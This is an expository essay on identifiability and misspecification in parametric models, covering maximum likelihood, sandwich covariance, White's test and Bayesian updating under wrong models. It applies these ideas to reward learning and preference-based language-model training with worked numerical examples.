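# Identifiability and misspecification in parametric models: what happens when the true reward is outside the model class

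## Reward functions, model classes and the two ways inference can fail

Reward learning is the attempt to infer what people want from what they do or choose. A researcher records demonstrations of a task, or asks people which of two answers they prefer, and fits a function that scores how good outcomes are. Developers of large language models rely heavily on comparisons. They fit a scoring function to human judgements, then train the model to produce responses that score well.

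Inference can fail in two ways even when the data are unlimited and the noise has averaged out. Several candidate functions may explain the data equally well, so the data cannot single out the true one. The function is then not identifiable, though a new kind of data can often fix this. The model is misspecified if none of the candidates explains the data. More of the same data won't fix misspecification, because the problem is the set of candidates.

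### The statistical vocabulary

A parametric model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of a finite list of numbers called parameters. For a coin, the parameter is the probability θ of heads, and the model class is the set of all values of θ between 0 and 1. An analyst who considered only fair coins and coins that land heads 60% of the time would have a model class with two members.

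Cui (2026), in *The Statistical Compass*, introduces likelihood with a yes/no observation. The model gives "yes" the probability θ and "no" the probability 1 − θ, so a particular record of n independent answers with s yeses has probability θ^s (1 − θ)^(n − s). The likelihood is this expression treated as a function of θ, with the data held fixed. Maximum likelihood picks the θ that makes the observed record most probable, which for 73 yeses in 100 is 0.73. Cui stresses that the likelihood is not a probability distribution over θ. Turning it into one requires a prior, which is a distribution of belief about θ held before the data arrive.

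The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly a model predicts. It is the average, over outcomes drawn from the true distribution, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the model's probability. If the true chance of a yes is 73% and the model's is 50%, the divergence is 0.73 × ln(0.73/0.50) + 0.27 × ln(0.27/0.50), or about 0.11. It is zero only when the two distributions agree. With enough data, maximising likelihood amounts to minimising this divergence. When no parameter value gives the true distribution, the value that minimises the divergence is called the pseudo-true parameter.

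### Rewards, policies and the assumptions that link them

A reward function assigns a number to what happens. For a delivery robot, it might give 10 points for arriving and subtract 1 for each minute on the road. For a language model, it takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, say 2 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, the robot's policy might be to turn left at a certain junction nine times in ten. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt.

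Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. The learner can't observe rewards directly, so it has to assume how they produce behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption a behavioural model and define it as a function from reward functions to policies. In the simplest behavioural model, the person always takes a best action. A common alternative, Boltzmann rationality, allows mistakes but makes worse ones rarer. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(β × value), where β measures how reliably the person chooses better actions. If β = 1 and one route home is worth 1 point more than the other, the person takes the better route 73% of the time.

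The Bradley–Terry model applies the same arithmetic to comparisons. It sets the probability that response A beats response B to σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to work by Zermelo in 1929, which Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. The older form gives each competitor a positive strength, whose logarithm is the reward. For example, a chess player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 in three games out of four.

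In the first stage of two-stage reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to comparisons by maximum likelihood under Bradley–Terry. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as "logistic regression on reward differences". In the second stage, they look for the policy with the highest expected reward, minus a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from a reference policy, usually the model before this training. If the reference policy gives A and B 50% each and the fitted reward puts A ahead by 1, the best policy gives A 73% with a penalty weight of 1 and more than 99.99% with a penalty weight of 0.1. A light penalty can therefore turn a modest difference in fitted reward into a near-certain choice, even when that difference is an error.

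### One pair of responses, two failures

Suppose A beats B in 73% of an unlimited number of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward difference is then ln(0.73/0.27) = 0.99, or about 1. The reward levels remain unknown, because rewards of 1 and 0 predict the same 73% as rewards of 101 and 100. More generally, adding a constant to every score changes no predicted preference (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*).

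This ambiguity is harmless for training a policy. The second stage of RLHF multiplies each response's reference probability by an exponential of its reward and rescales the results to sum to one, so a constant added to every reward cancels. But the ambiguity can matter for other uses. Under Skalse and Abate's definitions, an application tolerates an ambiguity if all the reward functions that the data allow lead it to the same output. An application that had to decide whether A is good enough to send at all would not tolerate this one, because comparisons between A and B don't show whether either is good enough.

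Some gaps in the data can be more harmful than a missing constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if all the rejected responses in a data set are obviously bad, the reward model may learn coarse preferences about format or refusals and nothing about subtle truthfulness. Two reward functions that score truthfulness differently would then fit the data equally well but train different policies.

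If we restrict the class to rewards equal to θ times the length of the response, and A and B are both 200 words long, the difference in reward is zero for every θ. Every member of the class therefore predicts 50%, while the true figure is still 73%. The KL divergence between the true distribution and the prediction is 0.11 per comparison for every θ, and a million more comparisons would only let us estimate it more precisely.

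A third case falls between these two. Suppose the learner assumes β = 1 but the person chooses more reliably, with β = 2. A true reward difference of 0.5 then produces the 73%, and the learner infers a difference of 1. The model fits perfectly, but the inferred difference is twice the true one. Under the strict definition, a model is misspecified only if no member of the class reproduces the data, so this one is not. Skalse and Abate use a wider definition and call a behavioural model misspecified whenever it differs from the process that generated the behaviour. The wider definition matters in practice because no check of fit on these comparisons would reveal the error, which carries over to the policy. With a penalty weight of 1, the policy chooses A 73% of the time, while the true reward would justify 62%.

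### The four combinations

A model can be identifiable, correctly specified, both or neither. We can illustrate all four cases by adding a response C that is 100 words longer than A and B. The true rewards are 1 for A, 0.5 for C and 0 for B, so C beats B 62% of the time and loses to A 62% of the time.

| | One parameter value fits best | Several values fit equally well |
|---|---|---|
| **The class contains the truth** | Bradley–Terry with B's reward fixed at 0: the data give A a reward of 1 | Bradley–Terry with no level fixed: the data give only the difference of 1 |
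| **The class does not contain the truth** | Length-only reward, with C compared equally often to A and to B: the data give θ = 0 | Length-only reward, with A compared only to B: every θ predicts 50% |

The failure in the lower left cell is easy to miss because the estimate converges, its error bars shrink, and nothing in the usual output indicates a problem. *Identified* also means less there than in the top row. In *Revisiting the Misspecified Cramér-Rao Bound* (2026), a work on the limits of estimation with a wrong model, the condition is that the best-fitting parameter be unique, and a unique best fit can still be wrong.

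The best θ also depends on which pairs are compared. If nine comparisons in ten set C against B, and one in ten sets C against A, the best θ rises to about 0.4 per hundred words, which implies that people like length. If the proportions are reversed, θ falls to −0.4, even though nobody's preferences have changed. *Finite-Sample LTI System Identification from a Misspecified Finite Model Set* (2026) describes the same problem in control engineering. The best estimate generally depends on how the engineer collects the data if the true system is not among the candidates, but not if it is among them and the inputs are varied enough.

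Either failure can also contribute to the other. *Misspecified Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Non-Uniform Group Orbit Recovery* (2025) studies signals observed through random transformations. In a simple example, each measurement centres on either θ or −θ. If the analyst knows that 70% of measurements centre on θ, unlimited data reveal its sign. If the analyst wrongly assumes an even split, θ and −θ fit equally well. The wrong assumption removes the identifiability that the correct one would have provided, but this case is fairly benign because the truth is still among the values that fit.

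*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a less benign example, in which people attend to some differences between responses more than to others. Uneven attention generally produces comparisons that no single reward function can reproduce. A richer model that also includes attention and default habits has a different problem. A continuum of combinations of reward, attention and habit accounts for the same choices, so the choices can't determine which combination is right.

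### Where the truth can lie outside the model

A reward learner makes several modelling choices, and each can exclude the truth separately.

The reward class may be too small. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot whose owner pushes its arm down because she wants cups kept close to the table. None of the robot's candidate objectives includes distance to the table, so it must interpret the push as evidence about something else. Keeping a probability distribution over objectives does not help, because such methods assume that one of the hypotheses is correct. Bobu and colleagues propose estimating β along with the objective. If the person's behavior looks close to random under every hypothesis, the hypotheses are probably wrong. They concede that this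 test can miss cases, because an input may happen to fit a wrong objective quite well.

The behavioural or preference model may be wrong even when the reward class is unlimited. People discount the future and respond to risk in ways that the standard behavioural models leave out. For comparisons, if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, Bradley–Terry requires A to beat C 88% of the time. If A beats C only 73% of the time, the ranking is still consistent, but no reward function fits these probabilities. Unlike the robot's failure, this one cannot be fixed by enlarging the reward class. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that larger neural networks can shrink the error from a limited class of scores towards zero, but leave the error from preferences that violate Bradley–Terry unchanged.

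The policy class may also be too small. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) considers a language model with d parameters and m prompt-response pairs, where d is far smaller than m, so the model cannot represent every possible assignment of probabilities to responses. For example, a policy whose only adjustable parameter shifts probability towards longer responses could never learn to favour A over an equally long B, however good the reward model. In two-stage RLHF, this limits the policy learned in the second stage but does not affect the reward fitted in the first. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy to comparisons in one step and treats it as an implicit reward, so limits on the policy also limit the rewards DPO can learn.

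In practice, the reward and policy classes often differ greatly. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines the two classes separately and allows each to include or exclude its target. It cites a 2022 system that paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

General theorems on maximum likelihood and Bayesian updating cover all of these cases, because they apply whichever part of the model is false. Theorems on inverse reinforcement learning mostly concern the behavioural model. Theorems on DPO concern the policy class, except where preferences violate Bradley–Terry, which makes the preference model wrong. Robot experiments like those of Bobu and colleagues test the reward class, and training runs on language models tend to involve all of these errors at once.

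### What different kinds of evidence can show

Most proofs in this area assume unlimited data, which is partly a strength because it helps narrow down the cause of a failure. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO can fail even with infinitely many comparisons from a true Bradley–Terry reward, so noise and careless annotators can't explain the failure. But such a proof doesn't estimate how often the failure happens.

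In a simulation, the experimenter can measure the error in the inferred reward because they wrote the true one. But the simulated person also follows a formula, and Skalse and Abate point to observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard formulas. Studies with human participants involve real misspecification, but nobody knows the true reward to check the inferred one against. Bobu and colleagues partly address this with case studies in which they know that the robot's hypotheses explain the input only in part or not at all. Their tasks are limited to motion planning with a handful of features, which is very different from judging essays.

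Training runs on language models come closest to actual use but are the hardest to interpret. A disappointing result may come from the reward class, the preference model, the policy class, too little data or poor optimisation. Good results can also have several explanations. Gopalan and colleagues report that their corrected version of DPO, which adds auxiliary variables to loosen the limits of the policy class, agrees better with held-out human preferences than the original. Their theory predicts this improvement, but the extra variables could help for other reasons, and agreement rates alone do not show which explanation is right.

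## Theorems on maximum likelihood when no parameter is true

The maximum likelihood estimate usually has a definite limit, called the pseudo-true parameter, even when no parameter value is true. Peter Huber proved in 1967, under mild conditions, that the estimate converges and that its errors become approximately normal. Akaike pointed out five years later that Huber's limit minimises KL divergence, according to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (Fortunati, Gini and colleagues, 2017). White (1982) unified these results in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* and added tests for misspecification. He credits Berk, who worked on the Bayesian version, with raising the question of convergence independently of Huber.

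### Why the estimate converges

Suppose the data x₁, …, xₙ are independent draws from a true distribution g, and the model offers a distribution f_θ for each θ. Maximum likelihood picks the θ with the highest average log-likelihood:

(1/n) × [log f_θ(x₁) + … + log f_θ(xₙ)]

For any fixed θ this is an average of independent quantities, so by the law of large numbers it approaches its expected value under g. Call that value λ(θ) = E_g[log f_θ(X)]. The KL divergence of the model from the truth is then

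KL(g, f_θ) = E_g[log g(X)] − λ(θ).

Since E_g[log g(X)] does not involve θ, whatever maximises λ also minimises the divergence. That value is the pseudo-true parameter, θ*.

The argument is still incomplete because the law of large numbers covers each θ separately, but the analyst chooses θ after seeing the data, and the sample curve could have a spurious peak somewhere among infinitely many values. The proof therefore needs uniform convergence, meaning that the largest gap between the sample curve and λ, over all θ, shrinks to zero. For any small interval around θ*, λ is below its peak by at least some δ > 0 everywhere outside the interval. Once the sample curve is within δ/2 of λ everywhere, it is higher at θ* than at any point outside the interval, so the estimate must lie inside. Since the interval can be as small as we like, the estimate converges to θ*.

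Uniform convergence holds if, for example, the log-likelihood is continuous in θ, the parameters lie in a closed and bounded set, and the log-likelihood doesn't take extreme values too often. λ must also have a single highest point. Both requirements can fail in reward learning. If A beats B in every comparison, the Bradley–Terry likelihood keeps rising as the reward difference grows, so no finite estimate exists. Independence matters less, because White extended the theory to dependent data that vary in distribution, as Shalizi describes in *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards*, a review of White's 1994 book.

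Fortunati and colleagues give the example of an analyst who fits a normal distribution to data from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. No choice of mean and variance makes the normal distribution match the Laplace. For a Laplace distribution with centre 0 and scale 1, the closest normal distribution has mean 0 and variance 2, which matches the true values. But under this normal distribution, the probability of a value beyond ±5 is 0.04%, while the true probability is 0.67%, about 17 times higher.

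### When several parameters fit equally well

If several values of θ minimise the divergence, they form the pseudo-true set. When the length-only reward is fitted to comparisons between A and B, which are equally long, this set contains every real number. The theorem then guarantees only that the estimate approaches the set. The value the software returns depends on incidental details, such as where the search starts.

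Kaido and Molinari (2024), in *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification*, extend the idea to models that only partly predict behaviour. In their running example, two firms decide whether to enter a market. When either firm could make a profit alone but not alongside the other, the model predicts that exactly one firm enters, but not which one. Each θ therefore implies a range of distributions, and Kaido and Molinari measure the KL divergence from the observed distribution to the nearest one in that range. The pseudo-true set contains the values of θ that minimize this divergence. If an added assumption makes the model predict a single distribution for each θ, the set reduces to White's pseudo-true parameter.

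Their approach addresses a problem that arises when a model is both partially identified and misspecified. The standard method keeps only the parameter values compatible with the data. If the model is wrong, very few or no values may remain. A researcher who sees a very small set could conclude that the data are informative enough to nearly identify the parameter, when the set is small because the model is wrong.

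### The sandwich covariance

The estimate also varies from one sample to the next, and the usual formula for its standard error assumes a correct model. Geyer (2013), in *5601 Notes*, derives the general formula in a few steps. Write s(θ) for the first derivative of one observation's log-likelihood, which statisticians call the score, and h(θ) for the second derivative. The expected score at θ* is zero, because θ* maximises λ. At the estimate θ̂, the scores of the n observations sum to zero. Expanding that sum around θ* gives

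0 ≈ Σ s(θ*) + (θ̂ − θ*) × Σ h(θ*),

which rearranges to

√n × (θ̂ − θ*) ≈ [Σ s(θ*) / √n] ÷ [−Σ h(θ*) / n].

By the central limit theorem, the numerator is approximately normal with mean zero and variance V, the variance of a single score. The denominator approaches J = −E_g[h(θ*)], which measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak. So θ̂ is approximately normal around θ*, with variance V / (J² × n). With several parameters, V and J are matrices and the variance becomes J⁻¹VJ⁻¹ / n. Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance, because V sits between two copies of J⁻¹. The derivation requires J to be invertible and θ* not to lie on the edge of the parameter space.

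The usual standard error comes from the simpler variance 1/(J × n), which is correct if V = J. A correct model guarantees this equality because probabilities sum to one. Differentiating ∫ f_θ = 1 twice gives ∫ f_θ″ = 0, and f_θ″ / f_θ equals s² + h. If the data come from f_θ, the expected value of s² + h is therefore zero, so V = J. If they come from another distribution g, the expectation is taken under g and need not be zero.

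Suppose an analyst estimates a mean using a normal model with variance fixed at 1, but the data have variance 4. The score is x − θ, so V = 4, while J = 1. With 100 observations, the usual standard error is 0.1 and the correct one is 0.2. A nominal 95% interval based on the usual standard error therefore contains the true mean only 67% of the time. In the abstract, White also calls the standard hypothesis tests invalid under misspecification.

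The usual standard error can be too small or too large. Buja, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Models as Approximations I*, regress the number of homeless people in 505 Los Angeles census tracts on tract features. For the share of industrial buildings, the sandwich standard error is 0.59 against the usual 0.32, which makes an apparently solid association unconvincing. For median income, the sandwich standard error is smaller, 0.11 against 0.19. They prove that for a regression slope the usual standard error can be wrong by any factor in either direction. However, the sandwich estimate needs a large sample, can be less precise than the usual formula when the model is correct, and can be badly distorted by a few extreme observations.

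### White's information-matrix test

White turned the equality V = J into a test, which averages s² + h over the observations at the estimated θ. If the model is correct, the average should be close to zero, and a value far from zero relative to its sampling error is evidence of misspecification. In the example with the wrong variance, the average approaches 4 − 1 = 3, so the test detects the problem easily. With several parameters, the test compares two matrices and may use some or all of their entries (*Specification tests for non-Gaussian ML estimators*, 2021). *Testing the Equality of Two Positive-Definite Matrices* (Cho and White, 2011) proposes several versions that are easier to compute.

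Passing the test does not show that the model is correct. In the length-only example, suppose C, the longer response, meets A and B equally often. The model gives C the same probability σ(θ) of beating either opponent. The best θ is 0, where s² is always 0.25 and h is always −0.25. The two averages cancel exactly in every sample, whatever share of comparisons C wins, so the test never rejects, however much data there is. The reward is still wrong, because A is better than C and C is better than B. The test misses this because it uses only lengths and outcomes, and the model is right that the longer response wins half the time. The error lies in the differences between A and B, which the model leaves out.

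Buja and colleagues describe another way a wrong model can pass the test. If the true relationship oscillates around the fitted line in the right way, the curvature looks like ordinary noise and the usual standard error happens to be correct. A wrong model may also pass because the sample is small or covers only a narrow range. Kaido and Molinari cite work by Andrews and Kwon showing that specification tests in partially identified models can have little power exactly when misspecification makes the results look precise.

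An estimate can still be useful when the model fails the test. The model with the wrong variance fails decisively, but its estimate of the mean is consistent. The length-only model, by contrast, passes but gives the wrong ranking. The test checks a property of the whole fitted distribution, while a user usually cares about one feature of it.

### Fitting a straight line to a curve

The simplest example of a moving target is a straight line fitted to a curve. Suppose y equals x² plus noise with mean zero, and an analyst fits the line y = a + bx with normally distributed errors. Each observation's log-likelihood is then a constant minus a multiple of (y − a − bx)², so maximum likelihood is the same as least squares. The noise does not affect where the best line lies. The pseudo-true slope is

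b* = (E[xy] − E[x]E[y]) / (E[x²] − E[x]²), with y = x².

If x is uniform on [0,1], then E[x] = 1/2, E[x²] = 1/3 and E[x³] = 1/4, so the slope is (1/4 − 1/6) / (1/3 − 1/4) = 1. On [0,2] the three averages are 1, 4/3 and 2, and the slope is (2/3) / (1/3) = 2. On [−1,1] both E[x] and E[x³] are zero, so the slope is 0. In general, for x uniform on [a,b], the slope is a + b.

| Where x is uniform | Best line | Share of variation in x² explained | Prediction at x = 2 (truth: 4) |
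|---|---|---|---|
| [0,1] | −1/6 + x | 94% | 1.83 |
| [0,2] | −2/3 + 2x | 94% | 3.33 |
| [−1,1] | 1/3 | 0% | 0.33 |

Two analysts who study the same relationship with the same method can therefore obtain slopes of 1 and 2, each with an excellent fit. Neither has miscalculated, and more data would only make each more certain of their own slope. Buja and colleagues suggest that this may explain some of the disagreement between studies in meta-analyses. A difference between the ranges that two studies covered is easy to see with one input but may be undetectable with many.

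The dependence on the distribution of x disappears if the model is right. If the true relationship were y = 3x, the best-fitting line would have slope 3 wherever the data lay. Buja and colleagues prove that, in linear regression, the best-fitting line can change with the distribution of x if and only if the true average of y is a nonlinear function of x.

The curve also affects the standard error. Suppose y has no noise and x is uniform on [0,1]. The fitted slope still varies between samples because each sample covers different parts of the curve. The sandwich formula gives a variance of 0.105/n, while the usual formula gives 0.067/n. With 100 observations, the standard errors are 0.032 and 0.026, and the usual 95% interval contains the pseudo-true slope only about 88% of the time. An analyst who assumes the line is correct would attribute all of this variation to noise in y.

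### Weighting the data towards where the model will be used

The pseudo-true parameter depends on the distribution of x, so an analyst can change it by weighting the data. In covariate shift, the relationship between x and y stays the same, but the model will be used on a different distribution of x from the one in the sample. In 2000, Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed the remedy of multiplying each observation's log-likelihood by an importance weight, the density of x where the model will be used divided by its density in the sample. The estimate then converges to the pseudo-true parameter for the new distribution. If the model class contains the truth, the unweighted estimate already converges to the right value and is usually more precise.

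For x uniform on [0,2], weighting towards [0,1] gives every point below 1 a weight of 2 and every point above 1 a weight of 0. The fitted slope falls from 2 to 1, and half the data go unused. A sample from [0,1] cannot be weighted towards [0,2], because it has no points above 1.

The same arithmetic applies to comparisons. When nine in ten comparisons set C against B, the length-only model gives θ of about 0.4. Weights of 5/9 on those comparisons and 5 on the comparisons with A make the two kinds count equally and bring θ back to 0. But 1,000 comparisons weighted this way are only about as informative as 360 split evenly between the two kinds, because the estimate depends heavily on the few comparisons with A. Weighting lets the analyst choose which approximation to estimate, but the model is wrong at both θ = 0 and θ = 0.4. Comparison counts play a similar role in DPO.

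Reweighting can also help detect misspecification. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) proves that, if a regression model is correct, reweighting the data by any function of x leaves its parameters unchanged. The paper therefore proposes refitting the regression repeatedly, with more weight on a different part of the range of x each time, and plotting how the coefficient changes. For y = x² on [0,1], splitting the data in half is enough to show the misspecification, because the slope is 0.5 on the lower half and 1.5 on the upper half, while a linear relationship would give the same slope on both. The check is more informative than a single test result because it concerns the coefficient that the analyst wants to interpret. It can't show how the relationship behaves beyond the range of the data.

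That last limit is serious for reward models because RLHF changes which responses the language model produces, so the reward model may be needed most on responses that are rare or absent in the comparisons. Importance weights could in principle correct for the shift, but they would be very large for rare responses and unavailable for absent ones.

### When the quantity of interest survives

Some estimates remain correct under the wrong model, as the mean did in the example with the wrong variance. *Revisiting the Misspecified Cramér-Rao Bound* gives a similar case with several sensors that measure the same quantity. The analyst assumes that all have equal noise, but one is different. The pseudo-true parameter still equals the true value, but the estimate is less precise than it could be. If nine sensors have noise variance 1 and the tenth has 0.01, the analyst's plain average has variance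 0.09, nine times the variance of the tenth sensor alone.

Gourieroux, Monfort and Trognon gave the general result for means in 1984, under the name pseudo-maximum likelihood. For certain families, including the normal, Poisson and Bernoulli distributions, the score has the form

(y − m(x, θ)) × a factor that does not involve y,

where m(x, θ) is the model's mean for y at a given x. If some θ gives the correct mean at every x, then y − m(x, θ) averages to zero there, and so does the score. That θ is therefore the pseudo-true parameter, however wrong the rest of the distribution may be. They also proved a converse, that only families of this kind offer such a guarantee.

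Stata's *Two faces of misspecification in maximum likelihood* illustrates this with a million simulated observations. It fits a Poisson model, which is designed for counts, to a continuous outcome whose mean is an exponential function of the inputs. The fitted coefficients are 0.501, −0.495 and 0.509, against true values of 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. The estimated effects of each input on the average outcome are also close to the truth. Using this model to predict the probability of a particular count would make no sense, because the outcome isn't a count. Breheny (2025), in *Likelihood theory*, gives a similar example with the Gamma distribution, where the best fit recovers the mean and variance but not the skewness or kurtosis.

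The same Stata article shows how the guarantee can fail. A probit model predicts a yes or no answer by adding normal noise with a fixed variance to a score and checking whether the total is positive. In the simulation, the variance depends on the inputs. The true average effect of one continuous input on the probability of a yes is −0.210, but the ordinary probit's estimates average −0.099 across 2,000 simulated data sets of 10,000 observations each. A test at the 5% level rejects the true value in every data set, even with sandwich standard errors. A probit that also models the variance recovers −0.210, and its test rejects the true value about 5% of the time, as it should.

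In the Poisson example, the extra variation did not change the form of the mean. But the mean of a yes-or-no outcome is the probability of a yes, which determines the entire distribution, so a model that gets the noise wrong generally gets the mean wrong too. The Bradley–Terry model has the same problem because its outcome is also binary. If people judge long responses less reliably than short ones, a model that assumes constant reliability will tend to attribute that unreliability to a smaller difference in reward.

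The misspecified model in the probit simulation still estimates at least one effect accurately. When a discrete input switches between two particular levels, the true average effect is −0.190 and the estimate is −0.193, and the test rejects the true value only 6% of the time. The same fit estimates another effect at less than half its true size, and nothing in the output shows which of the two estimates is accurate, so whether an estimate can be trusted has to be worked out separately for each quantity.

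### Is the best approximation worth estimating?

The probit estimates have valid standard errors, but only for the pseudo-true parameter, which is far from the effect of interest. David Freedman objected to this use of the sandwich in *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2006). He argues that the correction is hardly needed when the model is nearly correct, because the usual standard errors are then nearly correct too. If the model is seriously wrong, the sandwich may fix the variance, but the parameters probably mean little except as descriptive statistics, and he could see no clear reason to care about "the variance of an estimator for the wrong parameter".

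King and Roberts (2015), in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*, take a similar view but use the sandwich estimator as a warning of misspecification. If the usual and robust standard errors differ substantially, the model is wrong in a way that matters, and King and Roberts think it is quite optimistic to assume that only the standard errors are affected. They advise against settling for such a model because it will bias nearly every other quantity a researcher might compute.

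Buja and colleagues reply that flawed models are common in practice, because some flaws go undetected and researchers accept others for the sake of a simple summary. The best approximation is then a legitimate target if it can be interpreted. Even when the relationship isn't linear, they interpret the least-squares slope as the average slope of the lines joining every pair of observations, weighted by the squared distance between their x values. For y = x², the line joining the points at x and x′ has slope x + x′. On [0,1] these slopes average 1, which fairly summarizes how y tends to rise with x in that population. On [−1,1] they average zero, and Buja and colleagues accept that no overall direction exists there. Kaido and Molinari also favor the projection, because researchers often estimate a pseudo-true set in practice anyway.

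Buja and colleagues have the better case when the aim is to describe the population that supplied the data. Freedman's objection is stronger when someone acts on the estimate in a way that changes x, as happens when a developer optimises a policy against a learned reward. Suppose the true reward is x², the available options run from −1 to 2, and all the data come from [−1,0]. The best line has a slope of −1 and summarises that range accurately, since the reward does fall there as x rises. A sandwich standard error would correctly measure the precision of the estimated slope. But a developer who optimises the line would choose x = −1, which earns a reward of 1, while x = 2 would earn 4.

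## Theorems on Bayesian updating when every hypothesis is false

A Bayesian analyst keeps a probability for every hypothesis in the model class instead of picking one. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, then rescales the products to sum to one, which gives the posterior. A hypothesis that starts with probability zero stays there whatever the data, so if the prior gives the truth no weight, updating can only shift probability among false hypotheses.

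### Where the posterior goes

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the analyst considers only two hypotheses: the probability of heads is 1/4, or it is 3/4. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 3/4 by three, and each tail divides them by three. With equal priors, the posterior odds are 3 to the power (heads − tails). After 100 flips, heads typically lead by about 20, and the odds on 3/4 are about 3.5 billion to 1. The analyst is almost certain that the probability is 3/4, which is false, although it is a better approximation than 1/4. Its KL divergence from the truth is 0.05 per flip, against 0.27 for 1/4.

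The same thing happens in general. Each observation adds log[f₁(x)/f₂(x)] to the log odds of hypothesis 1 over hypothesis 2, and the average of these terms approaches the difference between the two KL divergences. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, give the resulting approximation for the posterior weight of θ after n observations:

p(θ) × e^(−n × (d(θ) − d*)),

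where p(θ) is the prior, d(θ) is the divergence of θ from the truth and d* is the smallest divergence available. Any hypothesis worse than the best loses weight exponentially fast, and a different prior only delays this, provided that it leaves the best hypothesis some weight.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved the basic theorem. Under certain conditions, the posterior ends up inside the set of KL minimisers among the hypotheses that the prior allows, which he called the asymptotic carrier. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a version for models with infinitely many parameters. Their version assumes that the prior puts enough weight near the minimisers and that the model is not too rich.

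Berk's theorem does not determine how the posterior behaves inside the carrier. If the model is correct and identifiable, the carrier contains only the true parameter, and the posterior converges to it. The carrier of a wrong model may contain several points, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior does not converge to any distribution over them.

### A fair coin and two biased hypotheses

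For example, if the coin is instead fair, the hypotheses 1/4 and 3/4 are equally far from the truth, each with a divergence of 0.14 per flip, so both belong to the carrier. The odds are still 3 to the power (heads − tails), but heads − tails is now a symmetric random walk. It returns to zero infinitely often and makes ever longer excursions in both directions between returns. The analyst's belief therefore swings for ever between near-certainty in 3/4 and near-certainty in 1/4.

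The swings are large even in short experiments. After 100 flips, the average gap between heads and tails is about 8, which gives odds of 3⁸, or about 6,500 to 1. In about three out of four such experiments, the odds are at least 81 to 1 in one direction or the other. After 10,000 flips, the average gap is about 80, which gives odds of about 10³⁸ to 1.

Such odds only compare the hypotheses with each other. Suppose the 100 flips gave 54 heads and 46 tails. These data favour 3/4 over 1/4 by 6,500 to 1. If the analyst had also considered a fair coin, the same data would have favoured it over 3/4 by about 22,000 to 1.

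A wrong model can also slow learning when one hypothesis is clearly the best. Grünwald and van Ommen show this with a similar coin in the longer 2014 version of a paper discussed below. If the true probability of heads is 0.6, the posterior favours the worse hypothesis after 50 flips about 6% of the time. If the true probability is 3/4, so that one hypothesis is correct, this happens about 0.004% of the time.

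Letting the probability of heads take any value between 1/4 and 3/4 would fix both problems, since the class would then include the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that filling the gaps between parameter values is not enough in general. The class must also contain every mixture of its members for learning to be as fast as under a correct model. The usual regression models don't contain these mixtures, because a mixture of two normal distributions can have two peaks, while a normal distribution has only one.

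### Credible sets with the wrong coverage

Even when a single parameter value is best, the spread of the posterior can be a poor measure of how precisely the data determine it. A 95% credible set holds 95% of the posterior probability. If the model is correct and reasonably smooth, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem implies that in large samples such a set also contains the true parameter in about 95% of repeated experiments.

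Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) proved in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that when the model is wrong, the posterior is still approximately normal and still centres on the maximum likelihood estimate. However, its variance is the one behind the usual standard error, not the sandwich variance, so the credible set is centred correctly but has the wrong width.

Their example is again the normal model with variance fixed at 1. If the data have variance 25, the 95% credible interval contains the true mean only 30% of the time. If the data have variance 1/4, the interval contains the true mean more than 99.9% of the time and is twice as wide as necessary.

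An analyst who reported many such intervals with 95% confidence would find that 70% of them missed their target. A strict Bayesian could reply that a credible set expresses belief and does not guarantee coverage, but the belief here depends on an incorrect variance.

### When Bayesian averaging prefers poor predictors

In these examples the posterior at least concentrates on the best hypotheses. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) describes an ordinary regression where this fails at realistic sample sizes. The outcome depends on four predictors, each with a coefficient of 0.1. The analyst doesn't know which predictors matter and averages over nested linear models with 0 to 50 predictors, using standard priors. All the models assume the noise has the same variance everywhere.

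In the control condition, the assumption of constant noise is true, with a noise variance of 1/40. In the other condition, a fair coin decides whether each observation has every predictor and the outcome exactly equal to zero, or follows the original equation with a noise variance of 1/20. The average variance remains 1/40. The model class still contains the correct regression line, and the zero points lie exactly on it, so only the assumption of constant noise is false.

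Bayesian averaging performed excellently when the model was correct, but when it was wrong, the posterior favoured models with far too many predictors. According to the longer version, average squared prediction error over roughly the first 100 observations was then about three times the best achievable. The posterior eventually recovered, though this took much longer with 100 candidate predictors than with 50. Under the correct model, the extra candidates made almost no difference.

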